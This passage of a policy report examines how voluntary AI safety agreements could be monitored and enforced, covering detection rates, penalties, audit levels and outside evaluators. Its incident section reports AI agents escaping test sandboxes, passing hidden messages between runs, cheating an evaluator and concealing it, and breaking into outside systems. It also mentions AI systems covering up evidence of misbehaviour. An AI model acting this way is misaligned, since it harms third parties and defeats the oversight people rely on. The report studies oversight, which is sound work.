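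The two boundaries meet at a detection rate of about 0.65 for every speed advantage s, because s cancels out of the equation at that point, so a government could aim for the right rate without knowing s. The rate does depend on the penalty, though. The boundaries meet at about 0.45 if the regulator stops unsafe developers completely, and at about 0.83 if it only slows them to the safe speed. A regulator that catches fewer unsafe developers therefore has to punish them more.

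Under the simple condition for an agreement, a severe enough penalty can make up for almost any weakness in detection. A signatory that could gain $30 million by cheating, and expects to get away with it nine times out of ten, still keeps the agreement if being caught would leave it $270 million worse off. In practice, regulators can impose only limited penalties. Bova and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could shut a powerful AI company out of its market, and cite Microsoft, which lost a major antitrust case and went on operating in the same markets. They prefer a penalty that halves a company's development speed, perhaps through extra security checks, and would reserve a complete stop for truly reckless conduct.

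Too much detection is mainly a problem for compulsory rules, because developers facing a low risk can decline to sign a voluntary agreement. The exception is when developers sign before they know the risk and it turns out to be low. A regulator that reliably catches violations will then hold them to an agreement they would no longer sign.

Even for compulsory rules, Bova and colleagues advise aiming for the highest possible detection rate, because flaws in new technology are hard to find and the rate is more likely to be too low than too high. If detection turned out to be very high, they would reduce the penalties, except where outsiders could suffer serious harm.

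### False alarms

Neither model lets a regulator punish a developer that did nothing wrong. Suppose this happens to an honest signatory with probability f, and that a mistaken finding costs it as much as a correct one costs a cheat. Honesty then has an expected cost of f × L, and the condition for keeping a promise becomes

q ≥ (G + f × L)/(G + L).

For the drone maker with $30 million to gain, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the necessary detection rate only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.62 if the loss is $20 million and from 0.3 to 0.335 if the loss is $70 million. False alarms could have a greater effect on the decision to sign, because an honest company can avoid them entirely by staying out. If it signs, they cost it an average of $1 million with the smaller loss and $3.5 million with the larger one. A company for which the agreement is otherwise worth $3 million would therefore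 sign if the loss were $20 million, but not if it were $70 million.

This weakens the argument for replacing frequent checks with severe penalties. Rarer checks would produce fewer false alarms, but perhaps not few enough to offset the larger loss from each one. If the drone maker's regulator raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of its inspections of honest companies, the expected cost to an honest signatory would be $0.6 million with inspections 60 per cent of the time and the smaller loss, and $1.05 million with inspections 30 per cent of the time and the larger loss.

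Some false alarms might be deliberate. Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty incentive, under which the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe conduct, could tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate breaches, especially when developers are behaving well and there is little to find. They expect this to encourage unsafe conduct. The condition above shows why, since a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less to lose by cheating.

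False alarms do more damage in agreements that have no fines, where members punish a breach by suspending cooperation for a time, because the suspension hurts everyone. Harstad and his co-authors study environmental agreements that punish breaches this way. They find that when monitoring is imperfect, countries can reduce both the length of the punishment and the chance of triggering it by investing in green technology that makes the agreement easier to keep. Similarly, a developer could build faster testing tools before it signs. It would then gain less by cheating, so the same detection rate would deter it more reliably.

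### Finding out too late

A regulator may discover a breach only after the cheat has gained most of the benefit. In the race of 100 steps, an honest signatory finishes in round 100. A cheat moves 1.5 steps per round until the regulator catches it and cuts its speed to half a step. If the regulator catches it after 20 rounds, the cheat has covered 30 steps and needs another 140 rounds, so it loses badly. If the regulator takes 50 rounds, the cheat has covered 75 steps and finishes level with the honest signatory. If the regulator takes any longer, the cheat wins despite the penalty.

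A regulator could therefore detect every breach and still deter nobody. Harsher penalties give it a little longer to act, since a complete stop works until the cheat finishes the race in round 67. Bringing the cheat back to the safe speed doesn't work even if the regulator acts after a single round, because the cheat keeps its lead. Bova and colleagues' table leaves out these effects because it gives a developer the same chance of catching up no matter when the regulator intervenes.

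Delay weakens fines as well. A company that values a payment three years away at 80 per cent of its size will treat a $50 million fine due then like a $40 million fine due now. If cheating brings in $30 million immediately, the chance of being caught needed to deter it rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

In principle, more frequent checks reduce the delay and raise the detection rate. If one check has a 20 per cent chance of finding a breach, four independent checks have a 59 per cent chance. But checks are often not independent. Bova and colleagues note that an audit might fail because the auditors had too little time or staff, or because they did not anticipate a new kind of safety problem. Repeating the audit helps if the auditors were short of time, but if nobody thought to test for the danger, later checks will probably miss it too.

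### Agreements that pay for their own monitoring

Inspections cost money, which the members of a voluntary agreement may have to provide. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, study treaties whose members pay an independent body to audit them and fine violators. They had in mind the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which has a compliance committee that can cut a violator's emissions quota for the next period.

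Most earlier models assumed that countries would do what they promised. The economist Scott Barrett defended this in 1998 by arguing that once countries are willing to join a treaty, enforcing it costs nothing. If one country cheated, the others would notice and leave, the treaty would collapse, and the cheat would be worse off. McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this works only if countries can observe each other's emissions perfectly and for free. Han's agreement between developers relies on the same assumption.

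A made-up example shows what happens without it. Suppose that when one country cuts its pollution, every country gains 10, but the country making the cut pays 35. No country would do this alone. If four countries all cut pollution, each gains 40, which is 5 more than it pays. If one of them left, the other three would gain only 30 each, less than the 35 each pays, and would stop cutting too, so all four have a reason to stay.

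But a member that secretly stopped cutting its pollution would save 35 and lose only 10. A one-in-four chance of an audit, with a fine of 100 for cheating, would cancel this gain of 25. If auditing one country with certainty costs 40, this monitoring costs 10 per member. Four members would then gain 40 each but pay 45, so the treaty needs a fifth member. If audits cost twice as much, it needs a sixth, so it can't form if there are only five countries.

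McEvoy and Stranlund's two main results are that when members have to pay for enforcement, agreements are worthwhile in fewer situations, but those that do form have more members. The added members can make the world better off overall. If the example has ten countries, their combined net gain is 275 under the five-member treaty, after paying for the audits, and 260 under the four-member treaty, which needs no audits. Inaccurate monitoring strengthens both results.

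The good news may not carry over to AI. A country outside a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts, but a developer outside Han's agreement faces rivals that respond by racing. There are also only a few leading developers, so an agreement that needs one more member may have nobody left to recruit.

The cost of monitoring would matter in both settings. At a risk of 0.6, two developers in Han's race each gain about 20 per round by signing, which leaves plenty to spend on inspectors. At a risk of 0.4, they each gain only about 5. Cheating is also most tempting at that risk, and the agreement needs a detection rate of 0.71, so developers would need the best monitoring when they have the least reason to pay for it.

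The record of existing treaties does not settle how much monitoring an agreement needs. McEvoy and Stranlund point to hundreds of violations a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and to customs officers who keep intercepting banned ozone-damaging chemicals. They also describe a dispute over what high compliance shows. Chayes and Chayes argued in 1991 that compliance is often high without formal enforcement, so enforcement is not a real concern. Downs and others replied in 1996 that countries may promise very little when nobody will enforce the promise. A perfect compliance record for an AI agreement could likewise mean that its members had promised very little.

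McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, apply their approach to companies. They find that an agreement can reach an environmental target more efficiently than an emissions tax only under three conditions. The members must pay for enforcement, the agreement must meet the government's target while leaving them at least as well off as the tax would, and the enforcer must have much better monitoring technology than the government or be able to impose a heavier penalty. Developers in a regulatory market would already be paying their regulators. Whether those regulators could detect more than a government agency depends largely on what developers let them see.

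## What private regulators can see inside AI companies

Most of the evidence that a developer has broken a safety promise is on the developer's own computers. A private regulator can test a released product as any customer could, but it learns about unreleased models, security and training only if the developer shares records or allows inspections. How many breaches it catches therefore depends on what the developer promised and how much access the regulator has.

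### What a breach would leave behind

Suppose several developers promise to test every new model for hacking ability before they release it. If they name an outside tester, a breach is easy to spot, because the tester knows whether it received the model and the release is public. Outside testers already evaluate some models before release without such an agreement. METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

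If developers test their own models, only they have the results. A regulator that asks for the test logs at release could find out within days that a test never took place. The regulator would need longer to discover that the developer ran a weak test, reported only the flattering results, or released a different version from the one it tested. It would have to repeat some of the tests and compare the two versions itself.

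A promise to keep model weights secure is harder to check. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A regulator inspecting the developer's systems might find a missing security control the same day. A theft could go undiscovered for months, or forever, because the evidence is in the developer's access logs and the thief has good reason to keep quiet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a company can protect its public service well and still leave its training machines and stored weights exposed. Tests of the public service would miss the problem. Brundage and colleagues add that at least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

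Inspectors can also be attacked. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

A developer might promise to limit internal use, for example by not letting an unreleased model write research code without human review. Outsiders wouldn't notice a breach, because nothing reaches the public. The evidence is in the developer's records of which models its staff and automated agents run, what permissions the agents have and how much computing power they use. Staff would probably know about a breach first, and a regulator might hear of it only through an interview or a tip. Studying the company's best-known model wouldn't help much because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers keep many others, including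 research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

A regulator can partly check a promise to slow or pause training, because large training runs use a lot of computing power. A regulator with live records of chip use might notice a forbidden run within weeks, provided the records were accurate. Small experiments are harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer that cheated this way would still need a bigger, more visible run to find out which ideas worked at scale.

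Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is breaking a ban on AI research. A private regulator could use some of them if its contract with the company allowed it. It could station auditors in the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It could have an AI system read the company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets, or ask five or more employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. But Scher is writing about an agreement between governments, and other methods on the list, such as search warrants, sting operations and intelligence gathering, require the powers of a state.

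Bova and colleagues' model uses one detection rate for all unsafe conduct, but in a real agreement the rate would differ for each promise. It might be close to 1 for a promise to give a model to a named outsider before release, and close to zero for small experiments that break a promise to pause. Developers that want their agreement to be credible could therefore choose promises that leave evidence outside the company.

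### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. Each level gives auditors more access than the one before and supports more confident conclusions.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could find | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors use several versions of a model remotely and see some internal documents. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
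| 2. Moderate | At least several months. Auditors get partial access to models' inner workings, samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across departments. | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years. Auditors get full access to all models, monitor continuously and can examine anything. | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
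| 4. Very high | Continuous. Auditors add tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams and surprise inspections. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

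At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This is a serious weakness for enforcing an agreement, because a signatory that breaks its promise to get ahead of a rival will usually hide it. An audit at level 1 or 2 is therefore more likely to catch a careless signatory than a dishonest one. The calculations in the previous section concern developers that cheat on purpose, and Brundage and colleagues would expect auditors to detect such cheating reliably only at level 3 or above.

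A regulator can make up for some of this by drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors do this, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies do the same. A signatory with something to hide would then have to falsify its records instead of just withholding them, which is harder and takes more people.

For the largest AI developers, the price of an audit is probably a smaller obstacle than what they would have to reveal. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to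 August 2026. This differs from McEvoy and Stranlund's treaties, where monitoring costs decide whether an agreement can form at all.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither was legally required to do this, so what followed gives some idea of how much leading developers will let outsiders see when they can set the terms.

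Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work. A Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

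Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the top tier and has similar publication rights.

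In a voluntary safety agreement, an evaluator's right to share its findings matters as much as its access. An evaluator in the lowest tier could discover that Anthropic had broken a promise but be unable to tell the other signatories. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on.

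OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four evaluators and gave each a separate task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

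OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December and states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they may see anything more. It can request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

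The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a particular problem for a promise to limit internal use. Transluce could see a breach and report it to the committee, but a rival that had signed the same agreement would not find out about it.

OpenAI also restricts evaluators' conversations with its staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak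 to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This would at least give other signatories a hint that something was wrong, but it would be poor grounds for a penalty.

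thezvi also observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A private regulator that enforced an agreement would have to do exactly this. The evaluators are studying how OpenAI's models behave, which can be valuable without revealing whether its managers keep their word.

METR has continued to publish on Anthropic, and by 5 November it had released reviews of the misalignment and automated research parts of the company's August risk report. OpenAI's programme has not yet published any reports, so there is no record to judge it by.

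### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several accidents in 2026 give a better idea of how long serious misconduct can go unnoticed. In the largest, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise an account of the incident by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, the agents got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI erased the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they relied on, but the agents set up another board within days of the tests resuming.

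The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The first warning signs had appeared about two months earlier. If engineers with full access can see the evidence and misread it, a visiting auditor could too.

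METR published its investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. METR, an outside evaluator, reconstructed a complicated event in about six weeks. But it knew what had happened and roughly where to look, so its success is little evidence that it would have found the problem on an ordinary visit.

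Such investigations also depend on intact records. In October, METR warned that AI systems had started covering up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into real organisations' live systems. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic therefore had the evidence for up to three months before finding it.

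Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose each of the four incidents appeared in a single, separate transcript. An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. With 10,000 transcripts, the chance would still have been only about 25 per cent. An automated search of all the transcripts is much better, as long as it can detect the relevant kind of incident.

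ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* places the disclosure of a break-in at an Australian government website in a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. That one public attack seems to have done more to bring other incidents to light than companies' existing routine checks.

### Why these cases do not give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of breaches found divided by the number that occurred. The incidents in the news supply only part of the first number. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, the news covered only a small share of the known incidents. Even a complete list of known incidents would leave out those that nobody noticed.

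The incidents also differ from breaches of an agreement in two ways that suggest deliberate breaches would be harder to catch. An attack on another company has a victim that may investigate and complain, whereas outsiders are unlikely to notice that a company has skipped a test. And a developer usually wants to know when its AI agents misbehave against its wishes, but managers who had decided to break a promise would have reasons to hide the evidence. However, many of a company's staff would usually know about a large secret project, and any of them might talk.

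### Short visits, few inspectors and old results

Outside evaluators usually have little time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with one month for all four companies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that developers have demanded very fast results from evaluators and limited what evaluators can learn about the models. A short assessment also makes evaluators depend on what the company chooses to share. METR based a 2025 review partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff, all provided by Anthropic.

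Few people are qualified to do this work. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. This is one outsider's opinion, but the number of people is certainly small. Money may be less scarce, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

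Because there are so few evaluators, the same ones work at different companies. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sharing a regulator could help with the problem from the previous section, that a signatory has to trust a regulator its rival chose, because each company would know how the regulator works and could expect similar treatment. But any danger that METR failed to look for would go unnoticed at both companies, and developers may worry that a shared auditor will leak their secrets to competitors.

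Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may change a model, loosen a filter or give the model a new tool. For example, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk from automated R&D, and METR found that conclusion inadequately supported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But Anthropic's report and METR's review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the more powerful model that Anthropic had by then developed.

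Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-moving things such as company governance once or twice a year, review each release or serious incident when it happens, and use automated monitoring for the behaviour of deployed models. The yearly checks are a weak point for an agreement. If a breach is equally likely to start at any time, a yearly inspection that always detects breaches will find it six months after it starts, on average. In a close race, that may be long enough for the company that broke the agreement to win.

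Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, so good test results can be misleading even when the audit is recent and thorough.

### How to measure detection

An oversight body could measure a regulator's detection rate by planting faults. It might add a report of a test that never took place, or delete a training run from a copy of the computing records. If the regulator found 12 out of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate would be 0.6, close to the best rate in Bova and colleagues' model. But with only 20 faults, the true rate could easily be between 0.36 and 0.81. In the earlier example with a disaster risk of 0.6, honesty became the better choice at a detection rate of about 0.38, so this result would not quite prove that the regulator was good enough. If it found 60 faults out of 100, the range would narrow to between 0.5 and 0.7.

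The same trial could measure false alarms by including records without faults. The main difficulty is making the planted faults realistic. A developer that wanted to deceive its regulator would probably hide a breach more carefully than an examiner would, in which case the trial would overstate the detection rate.

Repeat audits can be used to estimate how many breaches were missed, without inventing any. Suppose one team finds 12 breaches at a company and a second team, working separately, finds 10. If six breaches are on both lists, the first team found six of the second team's 10, which suggests that it detects about 60% of breaches. Its 12 breaches therefore imply a total of about 20. The two teams found 16 between them, so they missed an estimated four. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The method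 works only if the teams' chances of finding a breach are independent. If some breaches are too well hidden for either team to find, the estimated total will be too low.

Current reviews aren't set up for such a comparison. METR and SecureBio took different parts of Anthropic's August report, and OpenAI gave each of its evaluators a separate task. Dividing the work this way makes sense when evaluators are scarce, but nobody learns how much a second team would have found.

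Whistleblower reports offer a third check. If employees revealed ten breaches and the regulator had already found four of them, its detection rate for breaches that employees notice would be about 0.4. This estimate would require enough reports, and Scher suggests paying for them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

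Employees at AI companies may still hesitate to report concerns. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers AI safety, prohibits retaliation and includes a section on external reporting. However, thezvi reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from talking to evaluators. If so, a low number of reports might be due to fear rather than good conduct.

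Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these methods on an AI auditor. The nearest work tests the companies' own monitoring. In a test METR published in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In a similar three-week test published in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests found new weaknesses that the companies can now fix, but finding a way past a monitor doesn't measure how often it catches misconduct. Brundage and colleagues propose independent studies of audit quality and a non-profit body to oversee auditors under government-approved standards. That body could run trials of these methods on AI auditors.

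## What happens to a company that breaks its agreement

If a regulator can prove a breach, the developer faces the penalty it accepted when it signed the agreement. That penalty has to exceed what the breach was worth to the developer, which could be a great deal of money for the largest companies. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially in summer 2026 to sell shares to the public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more.

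Bova and colleagues imagine private regulators that can fine developers, order audits and revoke licences, but only under a system of compulsory oversight. A regulator enforcing an agreement between developers would depend mostly on the powers they had given it in their contracts. The table lists seven possible penalties. Its entries are estimates because there seems to be no record of a private regulator using any of these penalties on an AI developer.

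| Penalty | Who could impose it | How soon | Would a trillion-dollar company feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | A court or arbitrator, if another signatory sues | Months or years | Only if the award runs to billions |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money | Days, unless the company disputes it | Only if the deposit runs to billions |
| Lost certificate | The regulator | Days | Yes, if customers, insurers or governments insist on one |
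| Publication | The regulator, if its contract allows | Days | Depends on customers, staff and investors |
| Expulsion | The other signatories or the regulator | Weeks | Depends on what members get that outsiders don't |
| Required delay | The regulator, if the developer agreed to this in advance | At once, if the developer obeys | Yes |
| Referral to government | The regulator refers, and an agency or court punishes | Months or years | Yes, if the breach also broke a law |

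### Penalties in money

The fine needed to deter a company depends more on what it would gain by breaking its agreement than on its size. Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion, that releasing a model early would raise its value by 1 per cent, or $10 billion, and that the regulator catches 40 per cent of such breaches. To deter the developer, the penalty has to be at least $10 billion divided by 0.4, which is $25 billion. A fine of $100 million would deter only breaches that would gain the developer less than $40 million.

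Damages are an awkward way to reach such sums. A signatory that sued another for breaking the agreement would have to show what it had lost, which is hard if the other company skipped a test and nothing went wrong. If the company that skipped the test won the race, the loss might be enormous, but there would be a major dispute over whether skipping the test made the difference. The signatories could agree on a sum in advance, provided that a court would enforce it. The money would also go to a competitor, giving it a reason to make accusations.

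A deposit is quicker because the company has already paid and has to argue to get the money back. But it also costs honest signatories money. If a developer could earn 5 percentage points more by investing $25 billion in its own business than by leaving it in a deposit account, the deposit costs it $1.25 billion a year. A smaller developer couldn't raise $25 billion, so deposits would have to vary with the size of the company or the likely gain from cheating. Rosenbacke and colleagues already expect the fixed costs of oversight to fall most lightly on the largest developers.

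### Penalties that depend on other people

A certificate is valuable only to the extent that others refuse to do business with companies that lack one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to require outside supervision before providing money, insurance or computing power. They argue that hospitals and banks should prefer an AI supplier that can show who checked its system, because these buyers have to defend their decisions afterwards. They admit that this works only if buyers ask for that evidence.

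Cloud providers could apply the most pressure, because they supply chips, which every developer needs to train a large model. But some of them would damage their own investments by cutting off a developer that broke its agreement. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

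In a regulatory market, the law would indirectly help enforce voluntary agreements, because a developer could not operate without a licensed regulator, and a regulator might drop a customer that broke its agreement. However, the developer could then hire a competing regulator, which would have little reason to refuse a rich client that still met the government's targets. The threat of being dropped would be serious only if all the regulators turned the developer away, and a joint refusal of that kind might be illegal.

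A regulator needs few resources to publicize a breach. Bova and colleagues suggest that a developer might struggle to win users' trust if a competitor could show that its own evaluation was more relevant and reliable. But public pressure has a poor record of slowing AI companies. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). However, those developers had never promised to pause, and companies may find it more embarrassing to break a promise than to ignore a letter.

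Expulsion has a long history. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks settled payments through a clearing house. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how it examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion mattered because banks did business through the clearing house. An AI safety agreement mainly gives its members some assurance that their rivals will be careful, so expulsion hurts a company only if its rivals then stop being careful.

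The race model gives a rough estimate of the penalty from expulsion. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a signatory that cheats an honest partner averages a payoff of 61 per round instead of 51. Suppose the regulator detects the cheating only after the race is over and then expels the cheat. In the next race, the two developers have no agreement and average 31 each. The cheat therefore gains 10 per round in the first race and, if detected, loses 20 per round in the second. If both races matter equally, expulsion deters cheating as long as the detection rate is at least 0.5. If the first race decides who dominates the market, there may be no second race, and the threat of expulsion would then have no effect. Expulsion also lowers the honest developer's average in the second race from 51 to 31.

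A company might also leave before anyone can expel it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from its contract, restructure, or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. They recommend that the contract specify what happens in each case. A deposit would help, since the company would lose it by leaving.

Finally, the regulator could hand its evidence to a government. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several US state laws that might be relevant. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that skipped a test it had promised to its rivals might not have broken any of these laws. The referral would be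 stronger if the developer had also concealed a critical incident.

### Making a company wait

In both Han's agreement model and Bova and colleagues' regulatory market, the penalty for a breach is a delay rather than a fine. This has an advantage when the offender is very rich, because a delay sets a company back by the same amount of time however much money it has. Suppose a developer gains a month by skipping a promised test, and the regulator catches 40 per cent of such breaches. If every month is equally valuable, a delay of two and a half months cancels the average gain, and the regulator doesn't have to know whether the month was worth $10 million or $10 billion. In a close race, however, the months are not equally valuable, and a delay that starts after the offender has won is useless.

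A release ban is also weaker than the penalty in the theoretical models, where a punished developer makes less progress. A developer that has to postpone a release for ten weeks can keep training and may end up releasing something better. To match the penalty in those models, the regulator would also have to restrict training or research, which is harder to check.

Bova and colleagues consider total exclusion implausible for companies this powerful. A developer would also probably not sign a voluntary agreement if it believed that one breach could get it excluded and put it out of business.

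The developer would also have to let someone outside the company order the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor who could stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases of models above a set capability level, and AI agents working outside a sealed test environment. The contract would say how much evidence a stop requires and allow a quick appeal. In an emergency, the supervisor could order a short stop, which only a separate independent body could extend. As of October 2026, they could find no leading developer that had said who outside the company could order a stop.

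Developers can survive a delay. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. But the companies chose these pauses themselves, and they might be much less willing to accept one from a regulator, particularly if a competitor was about to release something.

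A regulator may also hesitate to use such a power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a series of steps, starting with a question, then a warning, then an order. Bank supervisors rarely need the last step, but the earlier ones work only if banks believe it could follow. A safety agreement could start with a delay of a few days for a minor breach, so that the regulator has some practice giving orders before it faces a serious breach.

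### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. Nobody monitored whether the companies kept them, and breaking them carried no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

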